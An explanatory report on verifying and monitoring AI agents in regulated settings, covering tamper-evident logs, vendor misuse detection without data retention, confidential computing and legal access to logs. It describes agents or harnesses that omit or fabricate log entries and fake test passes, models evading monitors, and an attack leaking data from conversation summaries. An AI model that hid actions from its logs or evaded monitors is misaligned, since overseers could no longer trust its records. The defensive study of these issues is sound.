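The proof was 608 bytes long and took 6.2 milliseconds to create and 1.0 milliseconds to check. This type of proof can also show that a value belongs to an approved list, so a bank could prove that a recipient is on the fraud team without naming the person.

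Proving that a particular model produced an answer takes much more computation. The figures below come from *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), which compiles results from several systems. A token is a word or part of one.

| System | Model | Speed of proving |
|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds for one pass over 2,048 tokens |
| DeepProve | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | Up to 174 tokens per minute |
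| DeepProve | Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | Up to 86 tokens per minute |
| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | 53 tokens per second |

A 1,000-token draft report would take about 6 to 12 minutes to prove at DeepProve's speeds, and both models are far too small to be much use to a fraud analyst. The same draft would take 19 seconds at Attestable's speed. Proving time may therefore soon matter less than access to the model. If the bank rents its model, only the vendor has the parameters, so the vendor has to create the proof.

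Even if a proof took no computation to produce, it would leave the most important questions open. Basu (2026) argues in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* that such a proof shows only that the model ran correctly, and a model can run correctly and still make something up. Similarly, the proof of the order limit covers only the number the agent's side committed to. If that number was $7,500 and the real order was for $75,000, the proof would be valid but would not show that the real order was within the limit. Gopalakrishna proposes that protected hardware certify which program read the number from the source, but tested this only with a simulated certifying authority.

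*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proves that no method can keep the data hidden for every check that depends on outside answers, such as a doctor's opinion or a laboratory test, however much computing time the checker has. A checker who doesn't trust the answers passed on by the party being checked has to ask the source, and the question can reveal the data. For example, a checker can't ask a doctor whether a claimant's medical letters support a denial without showing the doctor the letters.

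Chiesa and colleagues also found a solution to this problem. If the doctor signs the answer cryptographically, the benefits agency can prove that it has a suitable signed answer without disclosing the letters. The claimant then has to trust the doctor and the doctor's signing key, which seems reasonable. The method doesn't work for unsigned opinions.

The policy also has to be precise enough to compute, like "the recipient is on this list" rather than "the draft treats Keller fairly." A proof about the log covers only what was recorded in it.

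### Events that never reach the log

A hash chain doesn't reveal an event that the program never recorded, because the next entry links to the previous one as usual. Zhao proves that signing can't fix this. Suppose an agent sends three e-mails, two with a manager's approval and one without, and leaves the unapproved one out of its log. Its log is then identical to that of an agent that sent only the two approved e-mails. An auditor who reads only the log has to reach the same verdict in both cases, so they can't safely conclude that the agent always had approval.

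*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on real software by adding a hash chain to a coding agent's program and making the program falsify its own log in 28 runs. In half the runs, the program left out a reply from the model, and in the other half it added a sentence the model had never written. All 28 logs passed the hash chain's verification.

They also examined 16 programs for running agents and found none that keeps a log an outsider can check without trusting the program. One, SWE-agent, lost data even without interference. When the model issued several tool calls at once, SWE-agent rejected them and recorded neither the calls nor the rejection. Rejections for this or one other reason occurred in 19 of 28 runs.

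Reading a log carefully is a poor substitute for checking it against a second source. Dai and colleagues altered one place in each of 115 logs and mixed them with clean copies. Human readers, deciding by majority vote among three, flagged 37% of the altered logs and 10% of the clean ones. One AI model flagged 85% of the altered logs but also 42% of the clean ones.

### Checking one log against another

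Dai and colleagues got much better results from a second log outside the program's control. It recorded everything that passed between the program and the model, as well as the processes and file changes on the computer. A simple script then compared the two logs. Anything only in the outside log had been omitted from the agent's log, and anything only in the agent's log had been fabricated or changed.

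On 84 new runs, with the rules fixed in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on the clean logs. It worked even when the program gave the model false information. In 11 runs, the program changed a failed software test result to a pass before the model saw it, so the record of the model's traffic contained the false result. The outside log also contained the test's exit code, which showed that the test had failed.

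These were coding tasks of at most seven minutes, so the exact rates may not apply to a fraud team. The advantage of having two logs should still apply, because a program has to falsify both consistently to hide something, and it can write to only one.

The main drawback for a bank is that this second log contains another full copy of Keller's account history. Zhao advises keeping only the fields needed to check a particular claim in a second log. The bank needs only the mail server's delivery entries, not the messages, to check where the agent sent e-mail. To find an invented sentence in the agent's log, it needs the text of the messages, or at least a keyed hash of each one. Hashes work only if both logs store the text in exactly the same form.

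Zhao shows how such a check works with an invented firm that promises a person approves every external e-mail. The first step is to make the promise specific. Zhao's version covers e-mails with attachments sent in March, each of which needs advance approval that names the recipient and the attachment. The auditor then compares three logs, from the agent, the mail server and the server that issues approvals:

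- For one e-mail, all three logs agree. It complied with the policy.
- Another has only a confirmation in the agent's own chat window. If the approval server's log is complete and has no matching approval, this one e-mail disproves the claim.
- The mail server lists a fourth e-mail that is missing from the agent's signed log. Someone else may have used the same account, so the auditor can't tell who sent it.

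Confirming a claim about what an agent always or never does requires an independent log that would have recorded every exception, because a single exception can disprove the claim. The bank should therefore send all of an agent's e-mail through one server and give the agent its own account there.

Sequence numbers can help show that a log is complete, provided that the agent doesn't assign them. If the mail server numbers the agent's messages and the agent's log contains 41, 42 and 44, an auditor knows to ask about 43. An agent that numbers its own entries can omit an event and give its number to the next one, leaving no gap. In Cowork's telemetry, however, a break in the numbering may just mean that a paused session resumed.

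The mail server could also refuse to send a message until the agent's log contains an entry for it. Certificate Transparency is meant to have a similar effect, since issuers have a strong reason to log certificates when browsers reject unlogged ones.

### Receipts from the systems an agent uses

A receipt is a signed statement that a particular tool call took place. In Basu's system, the program that runs the agent signs a receipt for every call and compares the receipts with the model's response to the user. In 1,800 constructed scenarios, the comparison caught 94.2% of references to tool calls that never happened and 87.6% of wrong counts, and it added less than 15 milliseconds per response. Keller's supervisor could use such a system to learn that the agent never ran the web search it cites.

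These receipts are less useful to an examiner because the bank runs the program and holds the signing key. The signature is a keyed hash, so anyone who can check a receipt can also forge one.

Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, has the service at the other end sign instead:

1. The agent presents a signed access token that contains its owner's public encryption key.
2. The service carries out the request and writes a receipt with the time, the outcome, and hashes of what it received and returned.
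3. It encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, and signs it with its own key.
4. It posts the receipt to a public Merkle log, where the owner can find it by its token.

The agent can't forge these receipts or remove them from the log. Figuera acknowledges that the agent can avoid receipts by avoiding the services that issue them, that a service could collude with the agent's operator, and that services currently have no reason to take part. The public log also reduces privacy, because readers can see which service signed each receipt and which receipts share a token.

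In Keller's session, the bank itself runs the database and the mail server. Receipts from these systems would help the bank catch a faulty agent, but they would be of little use to an examiner who distrusts the bank. The search company is independent but unlikely to issue receipts. For such cases, *VET Your Agent* (2025) describes a notary that takes part in the encrypted connection to a website without seeing the text. The notary signs a commitment to the exchange, and the bank can later show an examiner selected parts of what the website returned. This proves what the website sent, but not that the information was correct.

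### Draft standards for agent records

There is no finished internet standard for agent logs. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards, has a working-group draft on identity for AI agents that says "Audit records MUST be tamper-evident". The draft creates no legal duty.

Individuals have submitted several more detailed drafts:

- Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, proposes a common format with a hash chain and optional signatures.
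- Emirdag (2026), in *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT*, adds an independent custodian for the evidence, checks for missing sequence numbers, and receipts for redactions.
- Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *Agent Auditing Architecture*, focus on how one agent's authority passes to another and changes over time.
- Sato (2026), in *The Governance Audit Record (GAR) for Agentic AI Systems*, defines a package of evidence for outside regulators.

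Anyone can submit such a draft, and it expires after about six months unless the author renews it. Sharif's current version expires in February 2027. The versions by Emirdag, by Kuehlewind and Birkholz, and by Sato were due to expire in October or November 2026.

Formal standards may arrive sooner. Zhao reports that an international standard on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, reached the final-draft stage in August 2026, and that a European one, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval in September. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that the EU AI Act's logging rules don't require cryptographic protection.

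A tamper-evident log is of limited use if it lacks the right fields. According to Zhao, the minimum fields in the IETF working group's draft include the action an agent requested but not details such as the recipient. A log with only those fields could prove that the agent sent an e-mail about Keller, but not who received it. Adding a salted commitment to the recipient's address would fill this gap without exposing the address to everyone who reads the log.

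## Automated monitoring when the AI vendor may not keep or read the data

The argument that oversight breaches confidentiality is most convincing when the overseer is an AI vendor looking for misuse of its model. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed publicly about whether a vendor can detect misuse without storing customers' text or letting its staff read it.

### What zero data retention covers

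Most regulated buyers wanted zero data retention (ZDR), according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. Under ZDR, the vendor promises not to store the data, but its model still has to process Keller's account history, and its software can screen each call as it arrives.

By default, OpenAI keeps logs for detecting abuse for up to 30 days, and these may include prompts and responses. If OpenAI approves a customer for ZDR, it leaves the customer's content out of those logs. The promise has exceptions:

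| What OpenAI may still keep | For how long |
|---|---|
| Images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material | No stated limit; OpenAI keeps them for manual review and legally required reporting |
| An encrypted cache of processed prompts, on the machine that ran the model | Up to 24 hours |
| Audio responses | 1 hour |
| Responses that the model produces in the background | About 10 minutes |
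| Data in services that ZDR doesn't cover, such as stored conversations | Often until the customer deletes it |

ZDR doesn't cover OpenAI's interface for agents, `/v1/agents`, so a bank that built its fraud agent there would leave data with OpenAI even if it had ZDR. If the bank runs the agent program itself and rents only the model, as in the Keller example, it can keep the protection. ZDR also doesn't bind outside tools, so the search company can store the agent's queries under its own terms.

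Anthropic offers zero data retention (ZDR) for eligible APIs, for products that a company runs with its own API key, and for Anthropic's coding agent on the Enterprise plan. Cowork on that plan has standard retention, so a fraud team using it already lacked ZDR when the rules changed in June.

### How the 30-day rule came and partly went

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30-day storage of all prompts and outputs for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, its most capable models at the time. The rule overrode existing zero data retention (ZDR) agreements, but only for those models. A customer could switch storage on for one group of users and keep ZDR for everyone else.

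According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, no employee could read the stored text by default. If software flagged a conversation, a small group of approved reviewers could open it, and a log they couldn't alter recorded each access. Anthropic deleted the text after 30 days unless the software had flagged it or the law required keeping it. For customers who used the models through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, the text stayed with Amazon or Google.

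Keller's bank would still have had to leave a draft suspicious activity report on another company's servers for a month. A stranger might also have read it, because software could easily mistake a session about suspicious transfers for fraud.

The GDPR allows a company to have a vendor store personal data, under a suitable contract and for a lawful purpose. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* therefore overstates the problem when it reports that financial, healthcare and legal firms couldn't adopt the models because storing proprietary data violates privacy frameworks and the GDPR. The obstacles were more specific, such as the OCC's approval requirement for examination reports. Customers also told Anthropic that they have to notify their own customers and rewrite contracts each time a new company holds their data.

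Anthropic wrote in an August risk report that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially "if competitors do not follow", but that it was essential for detecting sophisticated attacks (Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*).

The next week, on 19 August, OpenAI announced that it wouldn't do the same. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing, in which software looks for misuse across a customer's sessions but OpenAI's staff never see the text. OpenAI promised to publish a technical white paper in September.

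On 1 September, Anthropic announced its own alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in which the customer can store the text. Eligible customers could use Fable 5 and its successor with ZDR until the new system was ready. Anthropic kept the storage requirement for other customers, despite CX Today's title. Anthropic's *Covered Models* still lists 30 days as the default minimum, and the temporary exception, which Anthropic can withdraw, covers only the Fable models. Eligible customers can use the exception for internal business applications, and providers of certain products built on Claude may extend it to their eligible business customers.

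This exception is hard to reconcile with the claim that storage was essential, since some customers used the same models for some months with neither the old storage nor the new. Anthropic could reply that these customers posed less risk and that its real-time checks still applied. But it also had a financial reason to give way. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* points out that Anthropic gets most of its revenue from businesses and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

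By early December, both systems existed in some form. Kovacs reported on 24 November, in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (2026), that Enterprise Frontier Safeguards had entered public beta. According to *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026), it worked through Anthropic's own platform, Amazon and Google, with Microsoft to follow. OpenAI's developer documentation listed ZDR with Private Safety Processing as an option, with a separate setup guide. It also cited an appendix to the white paper for details of a variant in which OpenAI stores the text itself.

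### Whether detecting misuse requires stored data

Anthropic's case for storage, in both the June policy and the September announcement, comes down to this:

1. The most serious misuse stretches over many sessions and accounts.
2. Software that checks each exchange by itself and then discards it will miss such misuse.
3. To connect exchanges, the software needs data from the earlier ones.

Therefore, someone has to store data for a time.

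Good examples support the first premise. In one kind of attack, someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping the model will answer one. Pogorelec mentions an operation against roughly 50 organizations in which an AI agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen passwords from one session to the next. OpenAI's head of product policy described a user who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. Each question could come from an honest security engineer. However, all these examples come from the vendors, who don't disclose in their announcements how much of the serious misuse they find is invisible in single sessions.

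The second premise applies only partly to agents, because each call repeats the earlier text. Software that checked only the fifth call in the Keller session would still process almost the whole session. The gap is therefore mostly between sessions, or within very long ones if the program shortens old text to save space.

The third premise is true if "data" can mean almost anything. The analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia says in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that a system can't detect behavior over time unless it retains something over time. But it can do this without keeping the text. Software could catch hundreds of variations of one request by keeping a numerical fingerprint of each prompt and counting how many nearly match. It could catch an account that repeatedly comes close to breaking a rule by keeping one score per session.

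Stored text is more useful than stored scores when the vendor doesn't know in advance what to look for. If investigators learn in July of a new kind of attack, they can search June's text for it, but June's scores cover only what someone thought to check for in June. Anthropic's argument therefore supports storing some text, but it doesn't establish that 30 days is the right period, since a patient attacker could take six weeks.

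### Whether the vendor has to be the one that stores it

The June policy went further than this argument by having the vendor or its cloud partner store the text. Whether storing it is justified depends mainly on who is misusing the model.

If a thief has stolen an employee's password, the bank wants to catch the thief as much as Anthropic does, so it has every reason to keep the text intact and act on an alert. The same is true if the bank's own agent breaks into a database without being told to. In these cases the monitoring works just as well on text stored by the bank.

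If the customer is the attacker, alerting the customer does not help and may show the attacker what to avoid next time. The attacker could also delete the stored text, whereas a vendor with its own copy could still investigate. A supervised bank is unlikely to be an attacker, but the risk is serious with an unknown, newly registered company. It therefore makes sense that both vendors offer the arrangement only to customers they have approved.

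Vendor storage could also help catch an attacker who uses passwords stolen from several companies, because the vendor could compare the companies' sessions. If each company stores its own text, the monitoring software has to combine its findings from each company to spot the attack. Neither vendor states in its announcement whether the software does this.

Anthropic's redesign is evidence that vendor storage wasn't necessary for large, regulated customers. Anthropic has kept the June policy for everyone else, and the redesign gives no reason to think the policy was wrong for them.

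### The two systems compared

The table combines details from Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, Pogorelec, and OpenAI's preview and documentation.

| | Anthropic: Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | OpenAI: ZDR with Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|
| Who stores the text? | The customer, in its own cloud account | The customer, on infrastructure it controls |
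| Who holds the keys? | The customer | The customer |
| What reads the text? | Monitoring software that Anthropic runs, or that Amazon or Google runs for its own service | OpenAI's monitoring software |
| What signal comes out? | A "Safety Case" without prompts or responses, for the customer | A full alert for the customer; only a category and severity for OpenAI |
| Who reviews flags? | The customer's staff | The customer's staff, though OpenAI can act on the category |
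| What exceptions remain? | Each protection is optional; other enforcement continues | Possible child abuse images; OpenAI can make a model ineligible for ZDR |

Customer storage, customer keys and fully automated review, listed as optional in Anthropic's column, are three separate settings. A bank that turned on only customer storage would have Keller's text in its own account, but people at Anthropic might still review it. The bank's administrators should check all three settings.

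Holding the encryption keys also protects the bank less than it seems to, because the monitoring software has to decrypt text before analyzing it. The bank can stop future decryption by withdrawing the key, but it can't undo what the software has already read. The keys are most useful against a thief who copies the stored data or an employee of the cloud company.

OpenAI's later documentation weakens the contrast the company drew in August. OpenAI reserves the right to make models ineligible for zero data retention (ZDR) for particular customers, with advance written notice. One replacement is Private Retention, in which OpenAI keeps text in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure, without human review unless the law requires it. In the preview, customers controlled the keys to such storage. The later documentation describes the logs as encrypted but doesn't specify who holds the keys.

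Another replacement, Safety Retention, applies if OpenAI considers it reasonably necessary for investigating or preventing severe risks. It allows OpenAI to keep text that its software flags and have people read it. For a bank under Safety Retention, OpenAI's rules would be quite close to Anthropic's in June, except that Anthropic stored everything and OpenAI would store only flagged text.

For a bank with ZDR, customer storage also gives it a record of its agents' work. The bank would otherwise have to build that record itself, since Anthropic's compliance transcripts may not be available to it. But the record is one more log full of account histories that the bank has to protect and eventually delete. Gogia cautions that OpenAI's system isn't a forensic record of a company's activity, and that OpenAI doesn't claim it is. Neither system records what happened on the analyst's laptop, for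 instance.

### What the customers' endorsements establish

Anthropic's announcement includes about twenty endorsements. Anthropic consulted more than 100 customers, including a group whose named members are Wells Fargo, Goldman Sachs and three other large US banks. In its endorsement, Wells Fargo says the system gives it "exactly what we asked for" and explains that the bank holds the logs and keys while Anthropic runs the detection. Stripe, Snowflake and FIS, which supplies software to banks, are also enthusiastic.

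These companies know their own legal duties, so their approval is good evidence that the division of custody suits large financial firms. But it is weak evidence that the system works, because the companies wanted access to the models, several had helped design the system, and Anthropic chose which statements to publish. They also spoke in September, before the system was available. The endorsement in Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* has the same limits, because it praises OpenAI's willingness to listen and contains no test results.

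Cognition, which makes a coding agent, wrote that under Anthropic's system "customer data and identities never leave our side." Taken literally, this is wrong, because the prompts have to reach the model, which runs on Anthropic's or a cloud company's computers. Only the long-term storage stays with the customer.

Outsiders can't yet verify the most important claims. The announcements don't include figures on how much misuse the software catches or how often it raises false alarms. Outsiders also can't check the vendors' promises that no employee can read the text and that no copy remains after it moves to the customer's storage. Gogia believes verifying such a system is harder than building it.

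A customer can check somewhat more than an outsider. The customer's storage account can log every time the monitoring software opens a file, so a bank would notice if the software suddenly read far more than usual. With the vendor's agreement, the bank could also stage a harmless mock attack over several sessions and see whether an alert arrives. It can't see what the software does with the text after reading it.

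### Confidential computing

Confidential computing could partly fix this. Encryption usually protects data in storage and on its way between computers, but while a program works on the data, it is unencrypted in the computer's memory, where an administrator can copy it. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* describes how to prevent this by running the program in a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated part of the machine whose memory the processor keeps encrypted. The keys stay inside the processor, so even the company that operates the machine can't read the data.

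A bank could use such an environment to let a vendor's software inspect its sessions:

1. When the monitoring program starts, the processor calculates a hash of its code and signs the hash with a key that only the processor has.
2. The bank checks the signature and compares the hash with that of a version that it or its auditor has examined. This check is called remote attestation.
3. If the hashes match, the bank releases the key for its stored sessions to that program alone.
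4. The program decrypts the sessions inside the TEE, looks for misuse and lets out only a signal.

The program works on the data unencrypted inside the TEE, and the processor encrypts it again as it leaves, as France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, describes in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025).

The method is already in use. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* explains that attestation lets other people verify which code is running, and that nobody without authorization can change that code. Tinfoil runs AI models in TEEs, and its *Security and Privacy FAQ* says it keeps violation flags and conversation numbers from its chat service's safety checks, but not the conversations themselves. A paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic applies the method to the model itself, to protect both the customer's data and the vendor's model. Running the model this way would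 also hide Keller's account history from administrators during the five model calls.

Neither Anthropic's September announcement nor OpenAI's August preview mentions TEEs. But Tetali, who leads OpenAI's private infrastructure team, argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that TEEs can support safety checks without routine human access and give stronger guarantees than a written policy. Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the difficulties. Updates are a problem because any change to the program changes its hash, so someone has to examine each new version before the bank releases its keys. A week-long review would be too slow for a vendor that responds to new attacks within hours.

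Attestation also establishes only which program is running. It would succeed even if that program sent whole prompts to the vendor, so someone has to read the code. But the vendor has a good reason to keep its detection rules secret, since attackers could use them to avoid detection. According to ANSSI, a TEE doesn't hide the code a program starts with, although a small starting program can load more code from encrypted storage. The vendor could hide its rules that way, but the bank would then have verified only the starting program.

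One possible compromise is to make the small program control what leaves the TEE. Suppose it lets out only one of five categories and one of four severity levels. There are then 5 × 4 = 20 possible signals, and each can carry at most

log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits

of information, slightly less than a single random letter of the alphabet. Whatever the secret rules did, one alert couldn't contain Keller's name. The program would also have to limit how many alerts it sends and when, or hidden code could spell the name out over several of them.

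### Summaries instead of conversations

Vendors can also show their staff summaries of many conversations instead of the conversations themselves. In *Clio* (2024), Tamkin, McCain and colleagues described a system that Anthropic built for this:

1. A model notes the topic and other features of each conversation.
2. Software groups conversations with similar features.
3. A model writes a title and description for each group, with instructions to leave out private details.
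4. The system drops groups that are too small, and a model checks the remaining descriptions for private information.

Clio recovered the true mix of topics in nearly 20,000 invented conversations with 94% accuracy. On real conversations, it helped Anthropic find a network of accounts producing spam for search engines, although no single conversation looked like a violation. That supports the claim that some misuse is visible only across accounts. But Clio limits who reads the conversations without limiting who stores them, so it wouldn't have satisfied a customer with ZDR.

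Summaries can also leak private information. In *Cliopatra* (2026), Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz attacked a Clio-style system by adding conversations written to resemble a target's, so that the software grouped them together. The group then met the minimum size, but its description could still reveal the target's details. In tests with invented medical conversations, an attacker who knew the target's basic demographics and one symptom learned the target's medical history in 39% of cases. The model that checked for private information missed major leaks. At a benefits agency, an employee who can both use the agent and read the summaries could try the same attack on a claimant.

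Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee against such attacks. It requires the system to add randomness, so that one person's data barely affects the result. Let *D* and *D*′ be two collections of conversations that differ in one conversation, and let *M* be the system that produces the summary. *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible summaries,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ

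A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows, or wrote, every other conversation.

Liu, Cohen and colleagues built a version of Clio with this guarantee in *Urania* (2025). It adds randomness when grouping conversations, picks out keywords that occur often enough, and has a model write each summary from the keywords alone. They tested whether an attacker could tell that a given conversation was in the collection. The attack scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against a simple imitation of Clio, where 0.5 is chance. Both scores are close to chance, so the experiment doesn't establish much of a difference. A better reason to prefer Urania is that its guarantee also covers attacks nobody has tried.

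The same guarantee makes such summaries nearly useless for catching a single harmful session. Suppose ε is 1, δ is negligible, and the summary raises a false alarm 1% of the time when there is no harmful session. If someone adds one harmful session, the probability of an alarm can rise to at most

*e*¹ × 1% ≈ 2.7%.

A differentially private summary would miss a single harmful session at least 97% of the time. For ten harmful sessions, the limit is *e*¹⁰, or about 22,000, times the original probability, which is too high to matter in practice, so the summary could reveal a larger campaign. A system that protects whole accounts instead of single conversations could hide even that campaign if it came from one account. Differentially private summaries are good for learning how people use a model, but a bank that wants to find one misused session has to let something examine sessions individually.

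### How many sessions people still open

In both vendors' systems, software examines the sessions and people at the customer review what it flags. How much they end up reading depends mostly on how rare misuse is. Suppose a bank's agents run 100,000 sessions, of which 10 are harmful. The monitoring software catches 90% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

- True flags: 10 × 0.90 = 9
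- False flags: 99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000

The bank's staff have to open about 1,009 sessions to find nine harmful ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. At ten minutes per session, the review takes about 168 hours. The software also misses one harmful session. For half the flags to be correct, the software could wrongly flag only about one harmless session in 11,000.

The rates are invented, and 90% may be optimistic for software that sees little of the content. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that recent frontier models more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions.

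The bank could have a second program check the flags before anyone opens a session. If this program keeps 90% of the true flags and 5% of the false ones, about 8 true and 50 false flags remain. People then open 58 sessions instead of 1,009, but the bank misses two harmful sessions instead of one. These figures also assume that the two programs make different mistakes, which is doubtful if both rely on similar models.

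Connecting sessions can help more. Suppose the 100,000 sessions come from 1,000 accounts with 100 each, and all ten harmful sessions come from one stolen account. An innocent account gets one false flag on average, and the stolen account gets about ten flags. If the bank investigates only accounts with six or more flags, it will almost certainly catch the stolen one and will wrongly investigate about 0.5 innocent accounts on average. Staff would open roughly a dozen flagged sessions in total.

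This example is the best case for Anthropic's claim that monitoring has to work across sessions. However, the software needs to store only a count of flags for each account, not any text. The calculation also depends on false flags occurring at random, which they won't, because the fraud team's agents write about stolen money all day and may collect flags in nearly every session. The count also doesn't help if an attacker spreads ten sessions over ten accounts.

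Automated review therefore mostly moves the human reader from the vendor to the bank. Help Net Security notes that regulated firms now have to staff the alert queue themselves. That is an improvement for Keller, because a bank employee may be entitled to see her data when a vendor's employee isn't. But the bank can't simply give the work to its security team, because the flagged session may contain a draft suspicious activity report. A security analyst can safely receive only the Safety Case, which contains no prompts. The best reviewer is probably someone on the fraud team who didn't work on that case and has a different manager from the analyst who did.

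## Who can demand to see the log

A bank can choose which of its employees review a flagged session, but it has little say over what a regulator or a court may see. Most outside powers of access cover any records that exist, including logs the institution had no duty to keep. An institution that logs more than the law requires therefore has more records that outsiders can demand.

### Examiners

Bank examiners have the broadest access. Under 12 U.S.C. 481, the OCC's examiners can investigate "all the affairs of the bank", which surely includes what its AI agents did. The Right to Financial Privacy Act restricts federal agencies' access to customers' bank records but makes an exception for supervision, so the bank can't use Keller's transactions as a reason to withhold the log of her session. Privilege isn't much of an obstacle either, because a bank that gives its regulator a privileged document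 can still claim privilege against everyone else.

The Bank Service Company Act also lets regulators examine certain services that a bank buys from a vendor, as if the bank performed them on its own premises. The Act covers bookkeeping, statistical and similar functions, which probably include analyzing fraud alerts with a rented model.

Rule 17a-4(j) in the Code of Federal Regulations requires Keller's brokerage arm to promptly give the SEC the records it had to preserve and "any other records" subject to examination. Even if a firm successfully argued that prompts aren't communications, it could still have to hand over the ones it kept. This gives firms a reason to delete material they aren't required to keep, but so far the fear of fines for missing messages has mostly led them to retain it.

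### Rule 17a-4(i) and outside storage

If another company stores a broker-dealer's required records, Rule 17a-4(i) requires that company to file a written promise, called an undertaking, with the SEC. In the traditional version, the storage company acknowledges that the records belong to the broker-dealer and promises to surrender them on request. It also agrees to let the SEC examine them during business hours and to supply complete copies. The SEC can then get the records without the broker-dealer's cooperation.

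SIFMA wants the SEC to abolish this requirement. It argues that cloud providers make their services more secure by designing them so that the provider can't read customers' records. Some providers therefore refuse to sign, it says, and a firm then has to give up the service or use it without fully complying. SIFMA adds that the SEC doesn't impose this rule on any other kind of regulated company, has rarely if ever used it, and can compel the firm or its executives directly.

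SIFMA's first objection applies only to the traditional undertaking. In 2022 the SEC added an alternative for firms that can reach their records without the storage company's help. Under it, the company may promise only to "facilitate within its ability, and not impede or prevent" the SEC's access. A provider that holds encrypted files but no keys can honestly sign that.

The SEC's power is meant for rare situations, so its infrequent use isn't a strong objection to it. For example, the SEC can't easily compel a firm to hand over records if its executives have fled or it is destroying evidence. The alternative undertaking also covers a trustee who is liquidating a failed broker-dealer and needs its records.

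Encrypted files are useless to the SEC if only the firm has the keys. The rule partly addresses this by requiring either a senior executive or an unaffiliated third party to promise to supply electronic records if the firm fails to. But the firm can choose the executive, who may be the person under investigation.

A way to get the logs without going through the firm is worth keeping. The firm could store encrypted logs with a cloud company and appoint a third party that can decrypt them, so the cloud company wouldn't need to read them. This adds one more organization from which Keller's data could leak, though splitting the key between two people would reduce that risk.

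The rule also affects where firms keep agent logs. If the brokerage arm's only copy of a required record were an AI vendor's transcript, the vendor would probably have to file an undertaking. The firm can avoid this by exporting the required parts to its existing archive.

### The order to keep deleted chats

In a US civil lawsuit, each side can demand documents that are relevant and proportionate to the case, including documents the other side has a legal right to obtain from someone else. A bank therefore can't avoid the demand by storing its log with a vendor. If Keller sues, the bank will generally have to produce the account query and the delivery entries for the e-mail. But even under a subpoena, it must refuse to produce a suspicious activity report or anything that would reveal that one exists, and it must notify FinCEN of the demand.

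The best-known dispute over AI logs began with the copyright suit that the New York Times filed against OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023. The newspaper and other publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence of how the chatbot used their articles. In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to order OpenAI to preserve everything, but asked whether it could separate or anonymize the chats that users wanted deleted. OpenAI didn't commit to doing so. On 13 May, Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, ordered the company to preserve all output logs "that would otherwise be deleted", even if users requested deletion or privacy laws required it.

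According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, as well as companies that used OpenAI's models through its programming interface (API) without zero data retention (ZDR). It didn't cover the Enterprise and Edu plans or API customers with ZDR. If a bank had run its fraud agent through the API with ZDR, OpenAI would have had no record of Keller's account history to keep. On standard terms, the bank would have expected OpenAI to delete the history within 30 days, but the order would have required OpenAI to keep it indefinitely.

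OpenAI stored the data separately and limited access to a small, audited legal and security team. It also appealed to the district judge, Sidney Stein, who upheld the order in June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), Stein considered it a "permissible inference" that some users delete chats because they use ChatGPT to infringe copyright. Some may, but the order also covered users who had deleted chats about an illness or a debt.

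The two sides later agreed to end the duty to preserve new data as of 26 September 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) still requires OpenAI to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. OpenAI must also keep preserving logs from accounts linked to dozens of listed websites.

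Meanwhile, the publishers asked for the contents of 20 million other conversations, sampled at random from December 2022 to November 2024. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that the sample excluded business and API customers. OpenAI offered instead to search for conversations that involved the publishers' work, but Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample with identifying details removed. Stein affirmed the order in January 2026 and rejected the privacy objection, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more sets, of 78 million and 10 million logs, and to work out with the publishers how to de-identify them (order quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026).

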